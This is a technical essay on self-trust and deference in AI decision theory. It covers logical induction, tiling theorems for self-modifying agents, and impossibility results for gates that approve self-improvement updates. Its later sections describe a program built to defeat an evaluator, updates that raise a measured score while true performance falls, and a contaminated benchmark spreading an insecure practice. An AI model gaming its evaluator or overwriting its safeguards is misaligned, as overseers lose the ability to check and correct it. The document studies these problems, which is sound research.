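The anti-expert always favors the wrong answer, yet he passes the repaired test. If he and Ann both learned that his own probability for $a$ is 0.2, both could infer that $a$ is true, so they would agree. He also satisfies the averaged form of Reflection, because his average probability of 0.5 equals Ann's. The modest expert fails the averaged form, with an average of 0.55, although Ann would willingly let him make any decision that depends on $a$ and $b$. The averaged form is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deference.

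Dorst and colleagues propose to define deference by decisions instead. Ann defers to an expert if, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle it as by choosing an option herself. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{Ann}}$ for Ann's estimate of a quantity and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}$ for the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. Then for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

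$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{Ann}}\big(X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}(X)\ge t\big)\ge t.$$

If Ann learns that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, hers should be at least $t$ too. Her estimate doesn't have to equal the expert's.

The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of claims. Dorst had conjectured that a threshold rule for probabilities, including conditional ones, would be enough, but the group found a counterexample with the help of a computer. Each expert column below gives the expert's probabilities in one of three possible states.

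| State | Ann | Expert in state 1 | Expert in state 2 | Expert in state 3 | Bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −13 |
| Expected value of the bet | −0.26 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

Ann's probabilities pass every threshold test that involves only probabilities. But the expert would accept the bet in all three states, and Ann expects the bet to lose money.

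Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure. If a person totally trusts the probabilities she will adopt later, she is safe from Dutch books in which each bet's terms are the same in every state.

Most experts deserve deference only on some subjects, and even there, trusting an expert who has no self-doubt still differs from copying them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 100%, 80%, 20% or 0%, equally often, and Ann thinks that rain follows 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. On her own, she would decline a bet that pays 1 if it rains and loses 3 if it doesn't. The forecaster would accept it at 100% and 80%, which is worth $\tfrac14(1)+\tfrac14(-0.2)=0.2$ to her, so she would rather let the forecaster decide than choose without hearing the forecast. She would do better still, at 0.25, by hearing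 the forecast and accepting only at 100%.

People who defer to AI systems can use the same distinction. KataGo's estimated chance of winning, for example, usually stayed high until shortly before the ring attack succeeded. A spectator who knows about the attack can defer to KataGo's estimates in ordinary positions and override them when she sees a ring forming. She can do this without being better than KataGo at Go, but she has to know where its estimates go wrong.

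### Prices for mathematical claims

Ann's chess adviser learned nothing overnight except the results of his own analysis. Briggs's conditions don't describe this kind of improvement, because they concern a person who responds to new evidence, and Spohn explicitly sets aside abstract and formal questions. An ideal Bayesian doesn't need such analysis, because it is logically omniscient and already knows the answer.

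*Logical Induction* gives a theory of beliefs that improve through calculation. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. On each day $n$, the reasoner posts a list of prices, $\mathbb{P}_n$, and must buy and sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process outputs theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

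A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day, given all the prices so far. It must satisfy two restrictions:

- A program must be able to write out the day's trading strategy in time polynomial in $n$, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
- The number of shares the trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

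A trader's holdings have a value under each way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems announced so far. The trader exploits the reasoner's prices if these values, across all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits its prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarize the criterion as ruling out unbounded profits for any efficient trader with finite risk tolerance.

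Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was proved, every further purchase would bring a sure profit of 50 cents, and the trader could never lose more than it had spent before that day. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents.

*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders, caps the losses of each, and combines them into one large trader, giving less and less weight to those later in the list. On day $n$ it finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the trader's total gain never reaches one dollar. Such prices always exist because trades must vary continuously with prices. If the trader would buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between.

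A logical inductor can assign accurate probabilities long before a proof is available. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\ldots$ that are all theorems, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far too long to run. Without simulating the program, a logical inductor learns to expect by day $n$ that the $n$th run will give one of these outputs, although that run may finish much later.

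*Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough had turned out to be true, Hardy could believe the next one before anyone had proved it. This is a reason to trust a more capable agent on its record, but the theorem covers only a source whose claims are always right and take little computation to produce.

### The theorems on later beliefs

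Two of the theorems concern the inductor's own later prices. Let $f(n)$ be a day later than $n$ that a program can work out in time polynomial in $f(n)$. Let $X_n$ be a sequence of quantities between 0 and 1 whose definitions a program can write down quickly, such as the results of long calculations. Write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the inductor's estimate on day $n$, and $\approx_n$ to mean that the difference between two sides shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem on expected future expectations is

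$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n)\approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}\big).$$

The inductor's current estimate of a quantity approximately equals its current estimate of its later estimate. The quotation marks show that the inductor is reasoning about a description of its later estimate, which it hasn't yet calculated. If each $X_n$ is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it's false, this is the averaged form of Reflection.

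As the anti-expert showed, the averaged form is not enough for trust. The self-trust theorem is closer to Total Trust. Let $\varphi_n$ be a sequence of sentences and $\delta_n$ a sequence of positive fractions, both quick to compute, and let $p_n$ be a sequence of probabilities that are quick to compute from the prices. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\text{”}\big)\gtrsim_n p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)\text{”}\big).$$

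Here $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if not. $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta}(x>p)$ is a continuous version of the test $x>p$. It is 0 when $x$ is at most $p$ and rises linearly to 1 at $x=p+\delta$. $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a sentence, then under that supposition it is at least 95% sure of the sentence now, even if it currently thinks the sentence is unlikely. MIRI described this as some formal support for the intuition that real agents can often be reasonably confident in their future reasoning.

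A related theorem covers Ann's bet. Let $w$ be a number between 0 and 1 that is quick to compute from the prices up to day $f(n)$. The theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}X_n\cdot w\text{”}\big)\approx_n\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\cdot w\text{”}\big).$$

Suppose $X_n$ is 1 if White can force a win and 0 if not, and the later self bets an amount $w$ at even odds that White can. The payoff is $(2X_n-1)w$. By the theorem, today's estimate of this payoff is approximately today's estimate of $(2\,\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)-1)w$. This last expression can't be negative if the later self bets only when its estimate of $X_n$ is above one half. In the long run, the inductor therefore expects no loss from letting its later self place the bet, and it doesn't need to know which bets that self will accept.

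### Why Löb's theorem does not block this trust

Löb's theorem concerns a system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true". The self-trust theorem only compares estimates, with an error that shrinks over time, and involves no such proof. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong gave no positive result.

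Self-reference could still have caused trouble in another form. The market's version of the sentence behind Löb's proof is "if the price of this sentence today is at least 80 cents, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, traders would profit by buying, and if it were clearly higher, they would profit by selling. A logical system would have derived a contradiction here, but *Logical Induction* proves that the prices of such sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on.

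The self-trust theorem uses a blurred test for a similar reason. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "the inductor's price for $\varphi$ on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the later price will be 50 cents or more, then $\varphi$ is false under that supposition, so self-trust with a sharp threshold would be wrong for this sentence. If the inductor supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, its probability for $\varphi$ is about one half.

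This trust also does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. For any computable function $f$, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain, as $n$ grows, that no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols leads to a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 0 or 1.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these guarantees concern the long run, so they allow any amount of bad judgement on a particular day. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of \$1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that is too low after the named day. One of the two searches would always succeed,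 because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below \$1. But no program can decide provability in general, so a program that names these days cannot exist.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying possible lists until one works. It cannot concentrate on a question that matters, such as whether a particular plan is safe. Its inventors offer it as a theoretical ideal and hope it will help AI researchers design practical systems that reason reliably about programs and themselves.

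The theorems also assume that nothing corrupts the reasoner before the later day. They define the price $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}$ as the output of the same algorithm on that day, so nothing in the mathematics corresponds to LSQ. A real machine has to consider that somebody may alter its code or memory before then. It would then need something like Briggs's correction, with an estimate of how far its later beliefs will have drifted from the evidence.

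An agent that is right to expect its later beliefs to improve may still have no good reason to let its later self act on them. To choose between actions, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each of them, including those it will not take. If the agent is a deterministic program, supposing that it takes an action it will not take means supposing that a calculation has a result it does not have. A logical inductor eventually gives that supposition probability 0, and *Logical Induction* offers no guarantee that the inductor's beliefs about what would follow are reasonable.

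## An expected-utility maximiser that can overwrite its later choices

An agent that doubts its later choices can make them in advance. A person who expects to drink too much can give her car keys to a friend before the party, and a machine with access to its own code could edit it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to do this. Such an agent avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it still needs some reason to expect its later choices to be at least as good as any it could impose now.

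The paper treats an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. The agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to change what it does then. A design tiles if the agent always trusts itself at later moments. The definition of trust also applies between two different agents. A person trusts an AI if she has no cause to wish its decisions were different. An AI trusts people if it would let them make their own decisions, including a decision to switch it off. Demski and colleagues call their theorems mathematical sketches, and the theorems are still far from giving practical advice about either case.

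### Policies and self-modifying actions

An observation, $o$, is all the information the agent has when it decides, including its memory. A policy $\pi$ lists one action for every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other entries in the list. Every self-modifying action has a lookalike that overwrites nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to, so convincingly that no onlooker could tell the difference.

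Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart that doesn't include it but looks the same from the outside. In the counterpart, the robot only pretends to solder, and its policy from the start includes the choices that the soldering would have forced. Demski and colleagues call this counterpart the effective policy.

A further assumption is that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it comes to do it. A world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but one that punishes agents for being written in C++ is unfair. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since an unfair world could punish agents just for leaving themselves unmodified.

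### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Some ways of choosing give an agent an obvious reason to overwrite its later choices. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

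$$\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(100)=45$$

dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates its probabilities sees only a loss of \$10 and refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to force its later self to pay.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it keeps using its original probabilities, $p$. Write $u$ for utility and $\pi^*$ for the policy the agent actually follows. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that observes $o$ picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

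$$\mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\big).$$

This is the utility the agent expects if it supposes "when I observe $o$, I do $a$". On heads, it pays the \$10, because supposing that it pays also raises what it expects to receive on tails.

UDT 1.0 decides one entry of the policy at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability $r$, and that this doesn't depend on its present choice, red is worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$. It presses red whenever $r$ is above 2/3, and may end up with \$5 instead of \$10. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies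 and picks the $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^*=\pi)$, which here means pressing green twice.

Both versions require the agent not to know its own policy, since an agent that knew it would press red would find "I press green" contradictory. Functional decision theory, a related proposal, handles such suppositions differently. It needs facts about what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output, and *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that these facts do not exist.

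### Why choosing a whole policy proves too little

Tiling is easy to prove for UDT 1.1. In a fair world, a policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which includes none. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a choice it has not yet made. Such a calculation is infeasible for any powerful agent. With only 30 possible observations and two actions for each, the agent would have to compare more than a billion policies. A realistic agent has to do new reasoning when it meets a new situation, so Vinge's principle applies to it.

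UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it makes each choice only when the situation arises. The simplest tiling theorem for it adds the coordination assumption that if some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered separately, looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The button game violates this assumption, because always pressing green is the better policy but a single green press can look worse than a red one. With the assumption, the theorem follows in a few lines. But the assumption practically amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good, so it doesn't explain how an agent could come to trust them.

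### Trusting a choice known only by its rule

The paper's third theorem gives the robot an argument about its own decision procedure. Suppose the robot acts once in the morning and once in the evening. Let $V(a,b)$ be the utility it expects if it supposes that it does $a$ in the morning and $b$ in the evening, and let $V(a)$ be the utility it expects if it supposes only that it does $a$ in the morning. Let $N$ be the set of morning actions that are not self-modifying. The self-modifying morning action $m$ forces the evening action $b_m$, and $\hat m$ is the harmless lookalike of $m$.

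The robot can describe its evening action in two ways without knowing which action it is. Let $b_{\text{alone}}$ mean "whichever evening action has the highest expected utility considered by itself". Let $b_{\text{pair}}$ mean "whichever evening action belongs to the best pair", where the best pair is the morning action $a$ from $N$ and the evening action $b$ that together give the highest $V(a,b)$.

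The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action overwrites exactly one choice, in a different situation, and cannot force another self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then doing $b_m$ anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** "Argmax" is the mathematical term for whichever option gives the highest value. If the robot supposes only that it will do "$b_{\text{pair}}$" in the evening, and picks its morning action accordingly, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair offers.
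- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that "$b_{\text{alone}}$" and "$b_{\text{pair}}$" are the same action.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it will do "$b_{\text{alone}}$" in the evening, because that is what UDT 1.0 prescribes.

The proof compares soldering with the best the robot can do without it:

1. $V(m)=V(\hat m,b_m)$, by fine-grained fairness.
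2. $V(\hat m,b_m)\le \max_{a\in N}V(a,b_m)$, because $\hat m$ is one of the actions in $N$.
3. $\max_{a\in N}V(a,b_m)\le \max_b\max_{a\in N}V(a,b)$, because $b_m$ is one of the possible evening actions.
4. $\max_b\max_{a\in N}V(a,b)\le \max_{a\in N}V(a,\text{“}b_{\text{pair}}\text{”})$, by faith in joint argmax.
5. $\max_{a\in N}V(a,\text{“}b_{\text{pair}}\text{”})=\max_{a\in N}V(a,\text{“}b_{\text{alone}}\text{”})$, by action coordination.
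6. $\max_{a\in N}V(a,\text{“}b_{\text{alone}}\text{”})=\max_{a\in N}V(a)$, by knowledge of the decision procedure.

So $V(m)\le\max_{a\in N}V(a)$, and soldering is never strictly better than the best ordinary action. The robot knows only the rule that its evening choice will follow, and never works out what that choice will be.

The button game shows why the theorem needs action coordination. If the agent expects to press red the first time, red is the best second press considered alone, but the best pair of presses is green and green. An agent that could press green and rewire itself to press green again would correctly do both.

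In an earlier version of the proof, the coordination assumption was that learning one choice never changes which action is best elsewhere. This ruled out ordinary cases like leaving the car at the station in the morning, which changes the best way to get home. The newer version allows such effects, as long as the best evening action considered alone is also part of the best pair of morning and evening actions.

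### What the agent has to expect from its later choice

Suppose the robot will choose between two actions, $x$ and $y$, in the evening. One is worth 1 and the other 0, whatever the robot does in the morning. It will compare them that evening using a calculation that picks the worse action one time in five.

If the robot has no idea in the morning which action is better, forcing either one is worth 0.5 and leaving the choice open is worth 0.8, so it leaves its circuits alone. If it already knows that $x$ is better, forcing $x$ is worth 1 and leaving the choice open is still worth 0.8, so it solders its circuits to force $x$. The table includes some intermediate cases.

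| Probability in the morning that $x$ is better | Value of forcing $x$ | Value of leaving the choice open | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Leaving it open |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Leaving it open |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Forcing $x$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Forcing $x$ |

Faith in joint argmax requires leaving the choice open to be at least as valuable as forcing the action that now looks best. It holds in the first two rows and fails in the last two. In this example, it requires the robot to expect its evening comparison to be at least as reliable as its present opinion. That expectation is reasonable if the robot will have done more thinking by the evening, but not if it has already done the thinking and might make a mistake later. In the second case, overwriting the choice is sensible.

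The theorem doesn't allow for the robot having thought more by the evening. UDT 1.0 uses the same probabilities $p$ at both moments, so the robot compares the same expected utilities in the evening as it has in the morning. If these are 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, the assumption requires the robot to expect 1 from "whichever evening action comes out best", even if it hasn't yet worked out which action that is. If it allows for any chance of a mistake, its estimate falls below 1 and the proof fails at step 4.

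Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this requirement is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent does not have to know its later action, but it must either estimate how good that action will be as accurately as if it did, or overestimate it.

An approximate estimate is much easier to get, as Ann's forecasts of chess results show. If the robot's estimate in step 4 falls short by at most $\varepsilon$, the steps after it are equalities, so the shortfall carries through unchanged:

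$$V(m)\le \max_{a\in N}V(a)+\varepsilon.$$

The robot could then gain at most $\varepsilon$ by overwriting its evening choice. In the last row of the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, exactly what the robot gains by soldering. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned draft from June 2026, weakens the assumption in this way and then examines whether an agent could learn to make the shortfall vanish. It uses a theory of agents that learn from experience how good their options are.

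### Advisers that promise and deliver

Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed this theory, bounded inductive rationality, for agents with limited computing power. The agent faces a long sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks an available option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't take, so it doesn't require an account of what would have happened if a program had chosen differently.

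The agent judges a collection of hypotheses, which act as advisers. For every decision, each adviser recommends an option and promises a reward. The collection might contain every adviser that a program can compute within some time limit. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- It has a reason for every rejection. If an adviser keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that adviser by following its recommendations. The adviser's record is the total reward from these tests minus the total it promised, and the agent may go on rejecting the adviser only if this record falls without limit.

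Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment, which varies from one decision to the next, and a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a binary digit far along in the expansion of π. As far as anyone knows, an agent with limited computing power can predict such a digit no better than a coin toss.

One adviser always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because this adviser always delivers, the agent can reject it only finitely many times, after which the agent's estimates must be at least as high as the sure payment. Another adviser always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It delivers 0.5 on average, so its record improves with testing, and the agent's estimates must also rise to at least 0.49. Other advisers promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 or the sure payment, whichever is higher, and because it may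 not overestimate, it has to earn that much. To do so, it must bet on the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above, with ever rarer exceptions.

The theory also covers a problem that leads an omniscient agent into contradiction. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would know that the other option was better and switch to it. A bounded agent finds that the second option has given 0 every time it took it, while an adviser that predicts 0.5 from the first is always right, so it learns to take the first. Measured by missed rewards, it loses 0.5 each time, but it could not have got the 1, which is available only when it chooses the first option.

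Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before every decision. Each adviser bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and collects the reward. An adviser that promises too much therefore goes broke. Every adviser also receives an allowance, so even one with a bad record gets more chances. The total allowance paid in each round shrinks towards zero, but each adviser's allowances add up without limit over time.

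The agent unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than its advisers. If an adviser could work out the agent's choice within the time limit, it could always recommend a different choice and promise a better result. The agent would then never follow the adviser's advice when it mattered, so it could never gather the evidence to reject that advice. Lloyd's contrary program, which reversed every prediction of its own answer, limits predictors in a similar way.

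If the robot faced the same kind of decision every day, it could use such a theory to decide whether to solder. One adviser would recommend leaving the evening choice open and promise slightly less than 0.8. As long as the robot couldn't predict when its evening comparison would fail, it would get what this adviser promised, and it would learn to earn at least 0.8 on average. If there were a quick way to tell in the morning which action was better, another adviser would recommend forcing that action and promise 1, and the robot would learn to follow it. The robot would therefore rely on its evening comparison only as much as the comparison's past results justified.

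This kind of trust has limitations. The robot learns only in the long run, and the theory doesn't constrain its behaviour before then. The robot is also myopic, because it learns to maximise the reward from its present decision regardless of the consequences for later ones. Self-modification matters because of its later consequences, so the example works only if the morning and evening of each day count as a single decision. And if the robot's soldering were permanent, it couldn't return to its old design the next day and try again. Demski and colleagues expect that even a much better tiling theorem would have to restrict permanent changes, because a learning agent never observes all their consequences.

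*Tiling Without Omniscience* argues that, for an agent of this kind, the shortfall $\varepsilon$ averages out to zero over time. Its most general result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions for the two situations, though less and less often. The additive shortfall is easy to verify from the six steps above, but the later proofs depend on many further conditions and deserve more caution. Even if they are correct, an average of zero allows the agent to prefer an overwrite occasionally, and a single permanent one might remove a safeguard.

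### Updateless agents that are still calculating

Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, which represents beliefs that improve through calculation as prices in a market. Logical induction is difficult to combine with UDT because an updateless agent keeps acting on its original probabilities. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, since it has not had time to calculate, so the agent would base every choice on a nearly arbitrary first guess.

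A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests what the agent should do instead. The predictor's coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses first. Suppose the predictor pays out on tails according to what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. If $q$ is the probability of heads given the demonstration, paying is worth

$$-10q+100(1-q),$$

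which is positive when $q$ is below 10/11. The updateless agent therefore uses the evidence, just as an ordinary agent would. But suppose that the predictor pays out according to how likely the agent is to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent then does best to pay whatever the demonstration shows, as if the coin were fair.

In both cases, the agent still follows the policy that looked best at the start. It acts on the evidence if its action after one demonstration doesn't affect what it receives after another. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. A bad starting point would then do less damage.

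Nobody has yet worked out how to apply updateless decision theory (UDT) to what an agent learns from calculation. UDT needs a list of possible observations, but calculation gradually changes all of the agent's beliefs instead of supplying a separate observation, as a coin toss does. Treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation is difficult because a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any of the priced sentences. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that has rules for such long sentences and so provides a notion of observation. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would follow from each action it might take.

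More recent work has made progress by setting updatelessness aside. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), Demski describes a project with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors, where one inductor can represent people and another an AI. They translate the results of Dorst and colleagues on deference into logical induction. The AI model Claude did much of the mathematics and wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the exact statements they establish, and he had already found several large gaps between Claude's English claims and what Lean had verified. By his account, the project's model of trust also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. It therefore can't yet replace faith in joint argmax in the theorem about UDT.

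## An automated gate that must accept or reject each update

Demski's agents judge their own later choices. In most existing systems that change themselves, an AI proposes an update to its code or prompts, and a separate test suite or second model determines whether to apply it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* how reliable such a check can be. They call the check a gate and require it to always finish running and either accept or reject the update.

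### A program that does the opposite of what the gate decides

In their model, every agent is a program. The true score $J(p)$ measures how good agent $p$ really is, and there may be no way to calculate it. Replacing $p$ with $q$ is an improvement if $J(q)>J(p)$. The gate $V$ is a program that reads $p$ and $q$ and outputs 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. It should have two properties:

- **Soundness.** Every update that the gate accepts is an improvement.
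- **Completeness.** The gate accepts every improvement.

A gate that rejects every update is sound, and one that accepts every update is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. The score $J(p)$ is 1 if $p$, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise, $J(p)$ is 0.

For the proof, let $p$ be a program that outputs 0 and stops, so that $J(p)=0$. Given any gate $V$, we can write a program $q$ that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate's decision implies:

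$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q).$$

To run the gate on itself, $q$ needs its own source text, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always stops, so does $q$. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

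This result holds however long the gate takes to decide. Lloyd's contrary program works in a similar way, but his result was about predictors with limited time.

Moser and colleagues see $q$ as a formal model of an AI that learns to exploit its evaluator. The comparison is a little misleading, because exploiting an evaluator usually means getting a bad update accepted, whereas a sound gate rejects $q$ and only misses an improvement. Anyone who knows the gate is sound can work out that $q$ is an improvement, since the gate must reject it.

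### Rice's theorem

The result is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For a fixed current agent $p$, "scores higher than $p$" is such a property.

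Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their mathematical tools are classical. Their proof does produce a specific program on which a given gate fails, and it also works for many other scores, such as expected reward in a simulated environment. The score only has to depend on what the program computes and take at least two different values.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

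A gate's task might be easier if it didn't have to judge every possible update. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, which reads the current agent and the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one, and it must never return a proposal from the list that isn't an improvement.

This is impossible too. Let the first proposal be a program $q$ that runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks $q$ and 1 if it doesn't. Every other proposal is a copy of the current agent, which scores 0. If the searcher picks $q$, it has picked a program that scores 0. If it doesn't, $q$ scores 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement.

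Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate uses coin tosses and makes the wrong decision with probability at most 1/3 on any pair of programs. If it stops on every sequence of tosses, an ordinary program can work through all the sequences and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. A deterministic gate could then accept whenever this probability is at least one half. It would be sound and complete, and no such gate can exist.

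If the gate's code is secret, a proposer cannot deliberately construct $q$, but $q$ still exists, and the proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate that remembers earlier proposals behaves like a gate without memory in each state of its memory, so for each state some program defeats it. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that the person would judge correctly.

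### Tests with a time limit

Real gates usually run tests and stop them after a fixed time. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a searcher can run each proposal in turn for up to $T$ steps and return the first with a higher $J_T$ than the current agent. This searcher always stops, returns only proposals that raise $J_T$, and finds one if any of the proposals does so.

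The contrary program is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole search before answering. That takes more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. A small version has six tasks and a time limit of ten seconds. The original agent solves every task but takes eleven seconds on each. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and unable to solve another.

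| Agent | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that judges the measured score perfectly accepts all three updates. The same construction works for any even number of tasks. By the last update, the agent solves half of them in time and can no longer solve the other half at all. None of these agents runs the gate or reacts to it.

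Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer limit. A twelve-second limit would expose the loss in this example, but a longer limit would not expose a security flaw that none of the tasks tests for. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the score used to accept updates rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. It also describes an experiment in which contaminated benchmark tasks led a self-modifying system to adopt an insecure practice. Later versions inherited the practice, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark.

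### What undecidability does not show

Undecidability rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program. For example, Moser and colleagues' own argument begins with a program whose score they know because it outputs 0 and stops.

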